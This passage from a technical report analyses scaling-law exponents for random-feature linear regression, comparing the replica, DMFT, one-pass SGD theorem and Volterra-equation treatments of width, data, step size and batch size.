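The vector a₁ is independent of B and its entries have variance 1, so for large M the quadratic form is close to T = Tr B⁻¹. To find T, start from the identity

M = Tr(B⁻¹B) = Σ_{k>1} λ_k a_kᵀB⁻¹a_k.

B includes each a_k. Separating a_k from B turns its term into λ_kT/(1 + λ_kT), since removing one of many modes barely changes the trace. The identity becomes M = Σ_{k>1} λ_k/(λ_k + 1/T), which is the equation for the effective ridge with κ = 1/T. The excess risk is therefore κ/(1 + κ), which agrees with the general formula and falls as M^(-α).

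The student's error on mode 1 contributes κ²/(1 + κ)², and the other modes contribute the remaining κ/(1 + κ)². To pick up x₁, the student has to put small weights on features unrelated to the label. These weights have random signs, so they cancel when we average many students with different projections, leaving only the κ²/(1 + κ)² term.

The table compares the errors for this target when α = 2.

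| M or n | One student of width M, unlimited data | Average of many students of width M | One student with n clean examples, unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.00048 | 0.00091 |
| 100 | 0.00024 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000012 |

Increasing the width tenfold lowers the error of a single student by a factor of 90. It lowers the errors of the ensemble and of the student with limited data by a factor of 8,000 each. At M = n = 100, the width-limited error is about 2,000 times the data-limited error.

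The same stray weights appear when data are scarce, but they affect the predictions less. Training without a ridge then ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, so h is at right angles to w and its squared length is w∗·h = κ/(1 + κ), also of order κ. Most of this length lies along modes whose eigenvalues are near κ or smaller. The inputs barely vary in those directions, so the effect on the predictions is only of order κ². The exponent in n is still at most 2α.

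### What the other sources say

Paquette et al. and Defilippis et al. both give the lower ceiling in width. The published exponents, in this report's notation, are as follows.

| Source | Exponent in n | Exponent in M |
|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and colleagues, *A Dynamical Model* | min(β−1, 2α) | min(β−1, 2α) |
| Defilippis and colleagues | min(β−1, 2α) | min(β−1, α) |
| Paquette and colleagues | – | min(β−1, α) |

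Paquette and colleagues do not treat a fixed dataset, so their entry for n is empty. They write the eigenvalues as k^(-2α) and the teacher's weights as k^(-β), and their error at the end of training is M^(-2α + max(0, 1−2β)). In this report's notation, this is M^(-min(β−1, α)). Their analysis starts from a deterministic equivalent that they check numerically but do not prove for this problem. Defilippis and colleagues prove that their formula approximates the true risk under the conditions described in the replica section.

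The disagreement comes from the published exponent, which leaves out the noise C_q/M from the random projection. The DMFT equations of Bordelon and colleagues include this term. Solving them for the one-mode target with unlimited data gives κ²/(1 + κ)² from the signal and κ/(1 + κ)² from the noise, which add up to the exact answer. The formula of Atanasov and colleagues reproduces both the loss curves of Paquette and colleagues and those of the DMFT.

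The later paper on feature learning lists the effect of width more fully, but keeps 2α. With fixed features and leaving out the noise of SGD, its approximation for the loss is

t^(-(β−1)/α) + M^(-min(β−1, 2α)) + (1/M) t^(-(1−1/α)).

The last term describes the stray weights during training. The modes the student has not yet learned have a total variance of about k*^(-(α−1)), and the projection puts random weights of order 1/√M on them. With k* = t^(1/α), this gives the term above. By t = M^α, the term has fallen to M^(-α), the student has learned everything its width allows, and the true error stops falling. In the formula the term keeps shrinking, so the formula underestimates the error for easy targets at very late times.

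All this matters only if β is above α + 1, or equivalently if the sum of the teacher's squared weights is finite. Since α is always above 1, the condition fails for every target with β below 2, including the image tasks described earlier. Bordelon and colleagues note in both papers that natural data rarely have very easy targets. For typical natural data, every analysis gives a width exponent of β−1.

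### Compute for easy targets

The stray weights do change the compute rule for targets with β between α + 1 and 2α. Their contribution falls slowly with time, so it exceeds the unlearned signal well before the student has learned all the modes that its width allows. The best division of compute then makes t^(-(β−1)/α) equal to (1/M)t^(-(1−1/α)), which gives

M ∝ C^(1−α/β), t ∝ C^(α/β), error ∝ C^(-(β−1)/β).

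Training should stop before t reaches M^α. Paquette and colleagues describe training to the end in this regime as a waste of compute, because a wider student would reach the same error with less. For β above 2α, SGD noise also affects this trade-off.

A simulation by Paquette and colleagues, with widths from 200 to 12,800, distinguishes this rule from the simpler one. Its exponents are equivalent to α = 1.4 and β = 2.8, at the upper end of the range. The simpler rule, which includes only the final width-limited error and the time-limited error, predicts that the error scales as C^(-0.75) and the best width as C^0.42. The corrected rule predicts C^(-0.643) and C^0.5. The measured error fell as C^(-0.648), and two ways of estimating the best width gave C^0.508 and C^0.525.

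Agreement to the second decimal place is partly luck, since Paquette and colleagues estimate that students with more than 1,000 parameters come within only about 0.05 of the limiting exponents. Near a boundary between two regimes, the measured exponent can drift toward its limit over an extremely long range of compute. A fitted exponent there depends on the sizes used in the experiment as well as on α and β.

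## What has been proved for a single pass of SGD?

The proofs described so far concern a student that has finished training. In 2024, Lin and colleagues proved bounds for a student still being trained by one-pass SGD, which takes n steps on n samples.

### The assumptions

The bounds rest on five assumptions.

- The inputs are Gaussian, and their covariance H has eigenvalues λ_k = k^(-α) with α > 1.
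- The labels are y = w∗·x + ε, and the noise variance σ² is at least a positive constant.
- The entries of the projection A are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/M.
- The teacher's weights are random and uncorrelated with one another, and λ_k(w∗_k)² has the average k^(-β), where 1 < β < α + 1.
- The student starts from v = 0. Its step size starts at γ, which must be below a constant that depends on α, and halves after every n/log₂ n steps.

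The main theorem covers the case β = α, where every teacher weight has variance 1. A second theorem extends the result to the other values of β.

The step size has to shrink because noise in the labels would otherwise keep moving the weights. A fixed step size leaves an excess risk of roughly γσ²Σ_kλ_k/2, however many examples the student trains on. With the halving schedule, the step sizes add up to a total training time between γn_eff and 2γn_eff, where n_eff = n/log₂ n. For a million examples, n_eff is about 50,000.

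The limit on γ keeps single steps from overshooting. A step on input x multiplies the student's error on that input by 1 − γ|Ax|², and |Ax|² has mean Σ_kλ_k. This sum is 4.6 for α = 1.25, so a typical step overshoots if γ is much above 0.2.

The lower bounds require a random teacher because a particular teacher might lie in the subspace that the student can represent through A, and its approximation error would then be zero.

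### The theorem

For σ² = 1, the expected excess risk equals, up to constant factors,

M^(-(β−1)) + (γn_eff)^(-(β−1)/α) + min(M, (γn_eff)^(1/α))/n_eff.

The terms are the approximation error, the bias and the variance. The expectation is over the teacher and the training examples, and the statement holds with high probability over A.

The formula is simpler in terms of the number of learned modes, k* = min(M, (γn_eff)^(1/α)). The first two terms add up to about k*^(-(β−1)), which is the signal on the modes the student has not learned. The third term, the fitted noise, is k*/n_eff. Apart from the logarithm, both expressions match the heuristic accounts in the previous section.

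The theorem formally covers every n and M, but Lin and colleagues do not say how large M must be for the probability over A to be close to 1. The guarantee may therefore be empty for a very narrow student.

### Reducing the problem to M dimensions

The proof starts by fixing A. The student then performs an ordinary regression on the M inputs Ax, whose covariance is H_A = AHAᵀ. Its best possible weights are v∗ = H_A⁻¹AHw∗, and the label splits into

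y = v∗·(Ax) + ξ + ε,

where ξ is the part of the signal that no student with this projection can express. Because v∗ is optimal, ξ is uncorrelated with Ax. Both are Gaussian, so ξ is also independent of Ax, and the student cannot distinguish it from label noise. It therefore faces a linear problem in M dimensions with noise variance σ² plus the approximation error.

This step needs Gaussian inputs. With other inputs, ξ could be uncorrelated with Ax and still depend on it, and the lower bound would not follow. The upper bound needs only a condition on the fourth moments of the inputs.

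For SGD in a fixed number of dimensions, Wu, Zou and colleagues had already proved sharp bounds in 2022. Applied here, these show that the error above the best M-parameter predictor is at least a constant times

B + σ²V

and at most a constant times

B + (σ² + 3s)V,

where s is the variance of the signal in the label. B is the bias, which is the error that gradient descent on the population risk would leave after the same steps. The variance factor is

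V = (1/n_eff) [number of μ_j ≥ 1/(γn_eff) + (γn_eff)² Σ_{smaller μ_j} μ_j²],

where μ_1, …, μ_M are the eigenvalues of H_A. The bracket counts the directions that the student has had time to learn and adds a fraction for each slower one.

The signal variance s enters the upper bound because each step uses only one label, so the signal the student has not yet learned acts like noise in that step. If σ² is at least a constant, σ² and σ² + 3s are of the same order and the two bounds match, which is the reason for the assumption about the noise.

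### What the projection does to the eigenvalues

The remaining task is to find the eigenvalues μ_j, which depend on the random matrix A. Lin and colleagues show that μ_j stays within constant factors of j^(-α) for every j up to M.

The proofs split the features into the strongest k modes, with k a small fraction of M, and the rest. The k columns of A for the strong modes are nearly orthogonal because k is much smaller than the number of rows, M, so they change each strong eigenvalue by a relative amount of only about √(k/M). The infinitely many weak modes spread their variance almost evenly over the M directions, and together add about Σ_{i>k}λ_i/M to every eigenvalue.

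For α = 2 and M = 100, for example, the modes beyond the hundredth have a total variance of about 0.01. Spread over 100 directions, this adds about 0.0001 to each eigenvalue, which is the size of λ_100. The projection therefore hardly affects the leading eigenvalues and changes the last ones by a constant factor. A separate argument, which uses only the first 2M modes, shows that the smallest eigenvalue is not much below λ_2M.

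Lin and colleagues also treat a spectrum that decays more slowly, λ_k = 1/(k log^q(k+1)) with q > 1, whose sum barely converges. The weak modes then more than double the smallest eigenvalues of H_A, and the spectrum flattens beyond mode M/log M. The excess risk for β = α becomes log^(-(q−1)) M + log^(-(q−1))(γn_eff), which is not a power law. With q = 2, halving the error requires squaring both the width and the number of samples.

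### Bounding the three errors

The upper bound on the approximation error holds for any k up to M/2 and has two parts. The first is the signal on the modes beyond k. The second is the sum of the squared teacher weights on the first k modes, multiplied by a factor that is of order M^(-α) when k = M/2. This factor measures how much the weak features contaminate the strong ones in the student's input, so the second part is the error caused by the stray weights described in the previous section.

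The sum of squared weights, Σ_{i≤k} i^(α−β), grows as k^(1+α−β) if β < α + 1, and both parts are then of order M^(-(β−1)). If β > α + 1, the sum stays bounded and the second part becomes M^(-α), which matches the maximum width exponent of α that Defilippis and colleagues and Paquette and colleagues found. The paper's lemma for the approximation error gives M^(-(β−1)) with no upper limit on β, but its proof uses the growing sum, and the exact calculation for a target on one mode rules out such a result for very easy targets. The two theorems are unaffected because they assume β < α + 1.

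The lower bound comes from a short argument. The student's possible predictions form an M-dimensional space of functions. Among all such spaces, the one spanned by the M strongest modes of the target captures the most signal on average. Whatever the projection, the approximation error averaged over teachers is therefore at least

Σ_{k>M} k^(-β).

This inequality has no hidden constant, so we can compare it directly with the replica prediction. For α = 1.25 and β = 1.5, the sum is 0.200 at M = 100 and 0.063 at M = 1,000. The predicted errors of a fully trained student with unlimited data were 0.529 and 0.172, about 2.7 times as large. The prediction is consistent with the bound, and in these cases the error with a random projection is less than three times the error with the best possible choice of M features.

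The upper bound on the bias uses the fact that after n_eff steps of size γ, a direction with eigenvalue μ contributes in proportion to μ(1 − γμ)^(2n_eff). This expression peaks near μ = 1/(2γn_eff), where it is of order 1/(γn_eff), because the error has decayed along directions with larger eigenvalues and the factor μ is small for the others. The first k teacher weights contribute at most about Σ_{i≤k}(w∗_i)²/(γn_eff), and the other modes contribute at most their own signal. Choosing k = (γn_eff)^(1/α), or M/3 if that is smaller, balances the two contributions and gives a bound of order k^(-(β−1)).

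The lower bound on the bias counts only directions with eigenvalues below 1/(γn_eff), which the student has barely begun to learn. Direction j holds a signal of about j^(-β), and summing over these directions gives (γn_eff)^(-(β−1)/α). Such directions exist only if (γn_eff)^(1/α) is below a fixed fraction of M. After longer training this lower bound no longer applies, but by then the approximation error is as large as the bias term in the formula.

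Inserting μ_j ≈ j^(-α) into V gives the variance. About (γn_eff)^(1/α) eigenvalues exceed the threshold, unless M is smaller, and the rest add an amount of the same order.

### Why a wide student does not overfit in one pass

For this model, the theorem removes the apparent conflict between standard statistical bounds and fitted scaling laws. The variance is k*/n_eff, and increasing the width M raises k* only while M is below (γn_eff)^(1/α). With a million examples, α = 2 and γ near 1, this limit is about 224 modes. A student with a million parameters therefore fits about as much noise as one with a few hundred.

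The relative size of the variance follows from the same formulas. If the student is wide enough, n_eff equals k*^α/γ, so the variance is γk*^(-(α−1)) and its ratio to the bias is

γk*^(β−α).

When β is below α, the ratio shrinks during training, and the variance disappears from the leading order. Ignoring constants, the ratio is about 1% with 224 learned modes, γ = 1, and the image tasks' values α = 2 and β = 1.15.

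At β = α the ratio is γ, which does not shrink with n. Lin and colleagues describe the variance in this case as of strictly higher order than the other errors, but by their formulas that is true only if the width is the bottleneck. Otherwise the noise raises the curve by a constant factor without changing its exponent.

The theorem is stated with label noise, but for β up to α it also holds without it. Even if the whole signal counts as noise, as in the upper bound, the variance is no larger than the bias. The lower bounds on the bias and the approximation error do not involve the noise.

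Lin and colleagues attribute the small variance to implicit regularization: the training method limits the student as a penalty would, although the loss contains none. By the earlier comparison of early stopping with ridge regression, a training time of γn_eff corresponds to a ridge of about 1/(γn_eff). Since γ cannot exceed a constant, a single pass always acts like a ridge of at least order 1/n. The replica formula gave the exponent (β−1)/α for such a ridge.

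*The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (2021) compares single-pass SGD with ridge regression, each with its best settings. For Gaussian inputs, and for inputs with a single nonzero feature, SGD is never much worse than ridge regression and can be much better. One reason is that the error exponent of ridge regression saturates on very easy targets, while that of SGD does not. In *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026), a student starts from weights that ridge regression learned on a related task and then makes one pass over new data. Its error falls with the same exponent as the error of ridge regression with the best penalty, and no other method can guarantee a better exponent.

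Lin and colleagues conjecture that strong regularization also explains the missing variance term in the scaling laws of language models. Their evidence is that most of these models see their training data once or a few times, and that the simple law failed when Muennighoff and colleagues trained on the same data up to seven times. This fits the conjecture, but models also learn less from repeated text than from fresh text, which would break the simple law even if variance played no part.

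### Noise and the easier targets

If β lies between α and α + 1, the ratio of fitted noise to unlearned signal, γk*^(β−α), grows with training. At a constant starting step size, the noise eventually exceeds the signal. With 224 learned modes, α = 2 and β = 2.5, the noise is about 15 times as large as the signal.

The student should then learn fewer modes, as in the replica calculation for noisy labels. The best starting step size shrinks as n_eff^(-(1−α/β)), which gives k* ≈ n_eff^(1/β) and an excess risk of n_eff^(-(β−1)/β). The replica method gives the same exponent for ridge regression with the best penalty, so on these targets one pass of SGD is worse by only a logarithmic factor.

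One pass of SGD is suboptimal on harder targets, where β is below α. The student would do best to learn n^(1/β) modes, but one pass is only long enough to learn n^(1/α). With α = 2 and β = 1.15, the error falls as n^(-0.075) instead of n^(-0.13). Lin, Wu and Bartlett later proved that several passes over the data can close part of this gap.

The variance also changes the best way to split the compute C = M·n between width and samples. The table gives the resulting exponents, ignoring logarithms, alongside those from the previous section's noise-free DMFT rule.

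| | β ≤ α | α < β < α + 1, noisy labels | α = 1.25, β = 1.5, noisy labels | α = 1.25, β = 1.5, DMFT rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting step size | constant | n^(-(1−α/β)) | n^(-0.17) | constant |
| Error of a wide student | n^(-(β−1)/α) | n^(-(β−1)/β) | n^(-0.33) | n^(-0.40) |
| Best width | C^(1/(1+α)) | C^(1/(1+β)) | C^0.40 | C^0.44 |
| Best number of samples | C^(α/(1+α)) | C^(β/(1+β)) | C^0.60 | C^0.56 |
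| Error at that split | C^(-(β−1)/(1+α)) | C^(-(β−1)/(1+β)) | C^(-0.20) | C^(-0.22) |

With noisy labels, halving the error in the example takes 4 times the width and 8 times the data, or 32 times the compute, compared with 23 times under the rule without noise. At the best split between width and data, the step size does not have to shrink. The student has only n^(1/β) parameters there, which limits the fitted noise for any starting step size from n^(-(1−α/β)) up to a constant.

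### The logarithm

The logarithm in n_eff comes from the step-size schedule. With a million examples, the halving schedule gives a total training time of about a tenth of γn. If the bias exponent is 0.4, the unlearned signal is then about 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5 times as large as with a constant step size.

Lin and colleagues show that keeping the step size constant and averaging the weights over the whole run can avoid the logarithm, because the averaging cancels most of the noise. They prove the resulting bound for β = α. Chen and colleagues keep the final weights but change the schedule. The step size rises, stays constant for a fixed share of the run, and then decays exponentially for another fixed share. Under the same conditions on the data, target and noise, the bias becomes (γn)^(-(β−1)/α) without a logarithm. The logarithm remains in the variance, because the decaying steps average the noise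 over only about the last n/log n examples.

### The simulations

Lin and colleagues simulated one-pass SGD with σ = 1 and γ = 0.1 for targets with β = α, scaling the eigenvalues to sum to 1. They averaged the risk over 1,000 draws of the teacher and the projection, and fitted it as the sum of σ², a power of M and a power of n_eff. Hoffmann and colleagues had used the same formula to fit language-model losses.

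| α | D | Width exponent, fitted | Width exponent, theory | Sample exponent, fitted | Sample exponent, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The sample exponents agree to within 0.01, while both width exponents are 7% to 8% too high. One likely cause is that the simulated teacher has finitely many features. Cutting the spectrum off at D removes part of the signal that a narrow student misses, and the effect grows as M approaches D. For α = 1.5 and D = 20,000, the sum of k^(-1.5) from M to D falls with a local exponent of 0.54 at M = 100. For the averaged weights, the fitted width and sample exponents were 0.59 and 0.33 for α = 1.5, and 1.09 and 0.49 for α = 2, so the width exponent was again too high.

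The fits use n_eff, so their exponents aren't directly comparable with those from experiments that use n. Near n = 10,000, n/log n grows only as n^0.89, so an exponent of 0.33 in n_eff would appear as 0.30 in n.

The measured risk follows a smooth power law. The theorem does not guarantee this, because its bounds hold only up to constant factors and would also allow a curve that oscillates between them. The simulations include no targets with β above α, so they do not test the regime in which noise changes the exponent.

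### Comparison with dynamical mean-field theory

The theorem and DMFT describe the same student, here with training time t = γn_eff. Both give a time exponent of (β−1)/α and a width exponent of β−1, and for β up to α they also give the same best split of compute.

Lin and colleagues contrast their bounds, which hold at any finite M and n, with the single-resource limits of Bordelon and colleagues. The contrast is fair for the published exponents, but one can solve the DMFT equations with t, n and M all finite.

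The joint equations also lead to the theorem's formula. With plentiful data, the effective ridge satisfies

κ = z + κs₁/M,

where z is about 1/t. As long as z is much larger than M^(-α), the student has learned far fewer than M modes, the last term is small, and κ is close to z. Once z is much smaller than M^(-α), κ stops falling and stays at a constant times M^(-α). Up to constants, κ is therefore the sum of 1/t and M^(-α). The unlearned signal beyond mode κ^(-1/α) is then t^(-(β−1)/α) + M^(-(β−1)), the first two terms of the theorem.

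Bordelon and colleagues assumed that the loss is such a sum when they derived their compute rule. The theorem proves this for one-pass SGD on hard targets, up to constant factors and at every size. DMFT provides the constants, and it allows the number of steps to vary separately from the number of examples.

This separation affects how much compute each method needs. To learn k* modes from clean labels, full-batch gradient descent needs only about k* examples, but it processes all of them at each of about k*^α steps. With a width of about k*, this takes k*^(α+2) operations. One-pass SGD needs k*^α examples but only k*^(α+1) operations. For α = 2, learning ten times as many modes takes 1,000 times the compute with SGD and 10,000 times with gradient descent.

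The two compute exponents for α = 1.25 and β = 1.5, −0.20 and −0.22, do not contradict each other, because the DMFT rule assumes that label noise is negligible and the theorem assumes that it is not.

The exact rate without label noise remains open at these exponents. With the best step size for a wide student, the upper bound of Lin and colleagues falls as n_eff^(-0.33) and the lower bound as n_eff^(-0.40). DMFT predicts the same exponent as the lower bound. The gap arises because Lin and colleagues derive the upper bound by treating the signal as noise of constant size, although the unlearned part of the signal shrinks during training.

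## What does the noise of SGD add?

The noise in a mini-batch gradient is proportional to the student's current error, so it shrinks as the student learns. The loose upper bound at the end of the previous section treats this noise as constant, and tracking it step by step gives sharper results.

### One step with a fresh batch

Suppose each step averages the gradient over B new Gaussian examples. Fix the projection A, let μ_j be the eigenvalues of H_A as before, and let e_j be the error of the student's weights along the j-th eigenvector. Paquette and colleagues calculated the average effect of one step exactly. With a step size γ applied to the batch average, it is

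e_j² → q_j e_j² + (γ²/B) μ_j R, where q_j = 1 − 2γμ_j + (1 + 1/B)γ²μ_j².

The first term is the progress that gradient descent would make, apart from a small correction of order 1/B. The second is the scatter from using only B examples, and it grows with the current population risk R. Adding up all modes and all steps gives

R(L) = F(L) + Σ_{s<L} N(L−1−s) R(s), with N(s) = (γ²/B) Σ_j μ_j² q_j^s.

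Here F(L) is the risk without the scatter, and N(s) is the share of the risk at one step that remains as extra error s steps later. In a Volterra equation, an unknown function depends on a weighted sum of its own past values.

The sum of N(s) over all s is

Φ = (1/B) Σ_j γμ_j / (2 − (1 + 1/B)γμ_j).

If Φ reaches 1, the noise raises the risk, which in turn raises the noise, and the risk grows without limit. If Φ is below 1, training with a constant step size ends at a risk of R_∞/(1 − Φ), where R_∞ is the noise floor plus the approximation error. For small steps, Φ is about γΣ_kλ_k/(2B), which is the penalty for a fixed step size from the previous section divided by the batch size.

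For a wide student with α = 2, trained on one example at a time with a step size of 0.1, Φ is 0.088, so the final risk is about 10% above the noise floor. Batches of 10 reduce the excess to less than 1%. Larger batches also allow larger steps. The largest stable step size is 0.61 for single examples and 0.95 for pairs, and it cannot exceed 2 at any batch size.

In *Online Learning for the Random Feature Model in the Student-Teacher Framework*, Worschech and Rosenow (2023) argue that the noise of one-pass SGD averages out in very wide students if the step size shrinks as 1/M. But in their model the total variance of the features grows in proportion to M, which cancels the effect of the smaller step on Φ. If their nonlinear features behave like Gaussian ones, the noise raises the final loss by about 2% at the step size they simulated, which is too little to see in their plots.

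The equation also narrows the range of exponents left open in the previous section, where the bounds for clean labels at α = 1.25 and β = 1.5 allowed anything between 0.33 and 0.40. At unlimited width, the eigenvalues μ_j are the λ_k, F falls as t^(-0.4), and N falls faster, as t^(-1.2). The noise therefore multiplies the loss by about 1/(1 − Φ) and leaves the exponent at 0.40, the DMFT value. Paquette and colleagues point out that Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion had proved an upper bound with this exponent in 2021.

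### The same noise in DMFT

Bordelon and colleagues treat fresh batches by running their DMFT in discrete time. For step s, the equations for the typical variables become

g_k(s) = λ_k h_k(s) + u_g,k(s),

p_k(s) = u_p,k(s) + Σ_{s′≤s} R_q(s,s′) g_k(s′),

h_k(s+1) = h_k(s) − γ p_k(s).

The gradient noise u_g,k has variance λ_kR(s)/B and is independent from step to step. In full-batch training, the corresponding noise has variance proportional to 1/n and stays correlated over the whole run, because every step uses the same n examples. The response function R_Δ also disappears in SGD, because each step uses examples that have not yet influenced the weights. The projection A never changes, so its noise u_p,k and its memory R_q remain.

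In simulations by Bordelon and colleagues, smaller batches raise the loss but do not add a plateau. Their equations for this case contain no label noise, which would cause a plateau at a constant step size.

DMFT is also slightly inaccurate for very small batches because it omits a contribution of λ_k²h_k²/B to the variance of the gradient. This contribution is negligible when no single mode dominates the risk, but the strongest mode matters for batches of one example at α = 2. Omitting the contribution there gives a largest stable step size of 0.83, about a third above the exact value of 0.61.

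### Which error limits the best student

For α above 1 and clean labels, solving the Volterra equation gives a loss of order

t^(-(β−1)/α) + M^(-min(β−1, α)) + (1/M)t^(-(1−1/α)) + (γ/B)t^(-(2−1/α)).

The first three terms are the unlearned signal, the width limit and the stray weights from the section on power laws.

The last term is the noise of SGD. Most of it comes from the first steps, when the risk was largest and each gradient added random errors to the weights along every mode. SGD quickly corrects these errors along the strong modes, but at time t they remain in the modes with eigenvalues below 1/t. Those modes contribute about Σ_{k>k*}λ_k² with k* = t^(1/α), so the noise term decays with exponent 2 − 1/α. This exponent does not depend on the target, so for easy enough targets, those with β > 2α, the noise decays more slowly than the unlearned signal.

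Paquette and colleagues use these terms to find the best width for a compute budget C. They divide the plane of α and β into seven regions, which they number as four phases with subphases. The table gives five of these regions in this report's notation.

| Region | Phase | Errors that balance at the best width | Best width | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α > 1, β < α + 1 | Ia | unlearned signal and width limit | C^(1/(1+α)) | C^(-(β−1)/(1+α)) |
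| α > 1, α + 1 < β < 2α | II | unlearned signal and stray weights | C^(1−α/β) | C^(-(β−1)/β) |
| α > 1, β > 2α | III | SGD noise and stray weights | C^(1/2) | C^(-(1−1/(2α))) |
| α < 1, β < α + 1 | Ib | unlearned signal and width limit | C^(1/2) | C^(-(β−1)/2) |
| 0.59 < α < 1, β > α + 1 | IVa | SGD noise and width limit | C^(1/2) | C^(-α/2) |

In phase I, the number of parameters is the constraint, and gradient descent on the population risk would give the same exponents. In phase II, stray weights make it wasteful to train to the end. In phases III and IV, the optimizer is the constraint, and a less noisy algorithm might do better.

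In phase III, the noise limits the error exponent. For α = 1.4, the exponent rises with β until it reaches 0.643 at β = 2.8, and then stays there. Without the noise, a target with β = 4 would have an exponent of 0.75. The noise dominates only after an initial period, so a small simulation in phase III can show the balance of phase II instead.

For β up to α, phase Ia agrees with both the DMFT compute rule and Lin and colleagues' theorem for noisy labels. For larger β, label noise lowers the theorem's exponent, as the previous section showed. Phases II and III have no counterpart in that theorem, which assumes β < α + 1.

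The best width grows as C^(1/2) in three of the regions, and Paquette and colleagues suggest that this rule may be universal. The evidence for universality is weak, because a different pair of errors produces the square root in each region. In addition, the image task with α ≈ 2.0 and β ≈ 1.15 lies in phase Ia, where the best width grows only as C^(1/3).

### Spectra with α below 1

The bounds of Lin and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues require α > 1, because the sum of the eigenvalues is otherwise infinite. Paquette and colleagues allow smaller α by giving the teacher a finite number of features D, proportional to the width M. The sum Σ_kλ_k then grows as D^(1−α), and the step size must shrink by the same factor to keep Φ below 1. For α = 0.8 and a million features, the sum is about 75, so the step size must stay below about 0.027 with a batch size of one.

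The compute rule in phase Ib does not depend on α because the step size shrinks as the width M grows. A student of width M still needs a training time of about M^α to reach the lowest error possible at that width. Each step now adds only about M^(-(1−α)) to the training time, so the student needs M steps for every α below 1. Its compute is then M², and its error is M^(-(β−1)).

The DMFT rule also gives C^(-(β−1)/(1+α)) for these spectra if we measure compute as width times gradient-flow time. For α = 0.8 and β = 1.5, its exponent is 0.28, compared with 0.25 in phase Ib. The two calculations give the same loss at a given time, but their exponents differ because gradient-flow time is not a count of steps. The exponents are equal at α = 1.

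The table omits two regions. Phase IVb covers α between 0.5 and 0.59 with β > α + 1, where the noise is so large that the best student is wider than C^(1/2). Phase Ic covers α below 0.5 with the same condition on β, where the unlearned signal again balances the width limit. No simulation has confirmed the exponents of phase IV, because they apply only at widths larger than Paquette and colleagues could simulate.

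Throughout phase IV, a step size below the largest stable one works better. With the best step size, the two parts of phase IV merge, but the gain can be tiny. At α = 0.8 and β = 2, the error exponent rises from 0.400 to 0.408.

A target with equal weight on all modes has β = α, which is below 1 for these spectra. Most of its signal then lies in modes that a student with fewer parameters than features cannot learn, and the loss does not follow a power law.

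### What is proved and what is assumed

The Volterra equation itself is exact for Gaussian inputs and a fixed projection. It still contains the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a random matrix, which Paquette and colleagues replace with a deterministic equivalent. Their formula uses a function m(z) that solves

m = 1 − (1/M) Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ), with κ = −z/m.

Reversing the sign of z turns this into the DMFT equation for the response function R_q with unlimited data. Both approaches therefore rely on the same unproved step, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

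Paquette and colleagues conjecture, with numerical support, that the true average loss and the deterministic one differ by a vanishing relative amount, uniformly over all training steps. Existing theorems for ridge regression do not prove this because they cover the inverse (H_A + rI)⁻¹ only for positive r, while analyzing the training dynamics requires it at nearly all complex values of r.

The results after the replacement are theorems about the deterministic equation. If α > 1/2 and β lies between 1 and 3α + 2, away from the boundaries between phases, the solution stays within constant factors of the sum of F and the noise term. The proof expands the solution as a series of repeated convolutions with N and bounds the series. It requires a step size and batch size at most half as large as the stability limit allows.

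In phase Ia the exponents probably do not depend on the conjecture, because the bounds of Lin and colleagues on the eigenvalues μ_j, the approximation error and the bias already determine them. The predictions for phases II and III still depend on the conjecture, because they require more precise information about the stray weights.

### Bounds for changing batch sizes

In practice the step size and the batch size often change during training. Chen and colleagues proved bounds for this case under the conditions Lin and colleagues used. They use the step-size schedule described earlier, which peaks at γ. The batch sizes B_1, …, B_L can be any fixed sequence that sums to n.

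The influence of step s is

ω_s = γ_s² Σ_j μ_j² Π_{u>s}(1 − γ_uμ_j)²,

the share of the noise from that step that survives to the end. With a constant step size, this is B·N(L−s) from the Volterra equation, apart from the small correction in q_j. The effective batch size B_eff comes from averaging 1/B_s over the steps with weights ω_s. With high probability over the projection, the expected excess risk is then of order

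M^(-(β−1)) + (γL)^(-(β−1)/α) + (log L/(L·B_eff)) min(M, (γL/log L)^(1/α)).

For a fixed number of steps, the batch sizes affect only the last term, the variance. For a fixed number of examples n, larger batches also mean fewer steps. If every batch has size B, there are L = n/B steps, and apart from logarithms the bound depends on γ and B only through the ratio γ/B. As long as γ stays below its constant limit, multiplying both by 10 therefore leaves the order of the error unchanged and takes a tenth as many steps.

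The best ratio of step size to batch size, γ/B, depends on the target. For β up to α, the student should use the largest γ/B it can, so batches of one use the data best. With α = 2, β = 1.15 and a constant step size, batches of 100 raise the bias by about 40%. This agrees with Paquette and colleagues, who found that a batch size of 1 is best for a fixed amount of compute. For noisy labels and β between α and α + 1, the best γ/B falls as n^(-(1−α/β)), so the student can increase the batch size instead of shrinking the step. At α = 1.25, β = 1.5 and a million examples, the best ratio is about 0.1, and batches of roughly 10 do not worsen the learning curve's exponent.

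The bound also shows that, for a fixed total number of examples, the variance is smallest when the batch size B_s is proportional to √ω_s. Chen and colleagues tested this rule with α = 2, β = 1.5, 64 parameters, 512 examples and 64 steps, averaging over 300 runs. It cut the variance to 0.68 times its value with equal batches, close to the predicted 0.69. Starting with small batches and ending with large ones raised the variance to 1.50 times the equal-batch value. The decaying step size already suppresses noise at the end of the schedule, so the large late batches went to steps with little influence. To use the rule, a practitioner would have to estimate the eigenvalues μ_j.

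### Step sizes that adapt

Popular optimizers rescale each update according to the size of recent gradients. Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026) isolate this effect in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* by dividing every gradient by its length, which makes all updates equally long. As the gradient shrinks during training, the effective step size grows.

The gain follows from a change of clock. Let τ be the time in ordinary gradient flow, where the loss falls as τ^(-r) with r = (β−1)/α. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient length, up to a constant, so this length is proportional to τ^(-(r+1)/2). The normalized clock t advances in proportion to the gradient length times dτ, so t grows as τ^((1−r)/2) when r < 1. The loss therefore falls as

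t^(-2r/(1−r)).

For α = 1.25 and β = 1.5, the exponent rises from 0.4 to 1.33. For the image task's exponents, it rises only from 0.075 to 0.16. At r = 1, where β = α + 1, the loss falls exponentially. For larger β, the formula predicts the loss reaches zero in a finite time.

The acceleration cannot last, because the effective step size keeps growing until something stops it. Lavie and colleagues find three outcomes with a DMFT in which batch size, width and D grow together:

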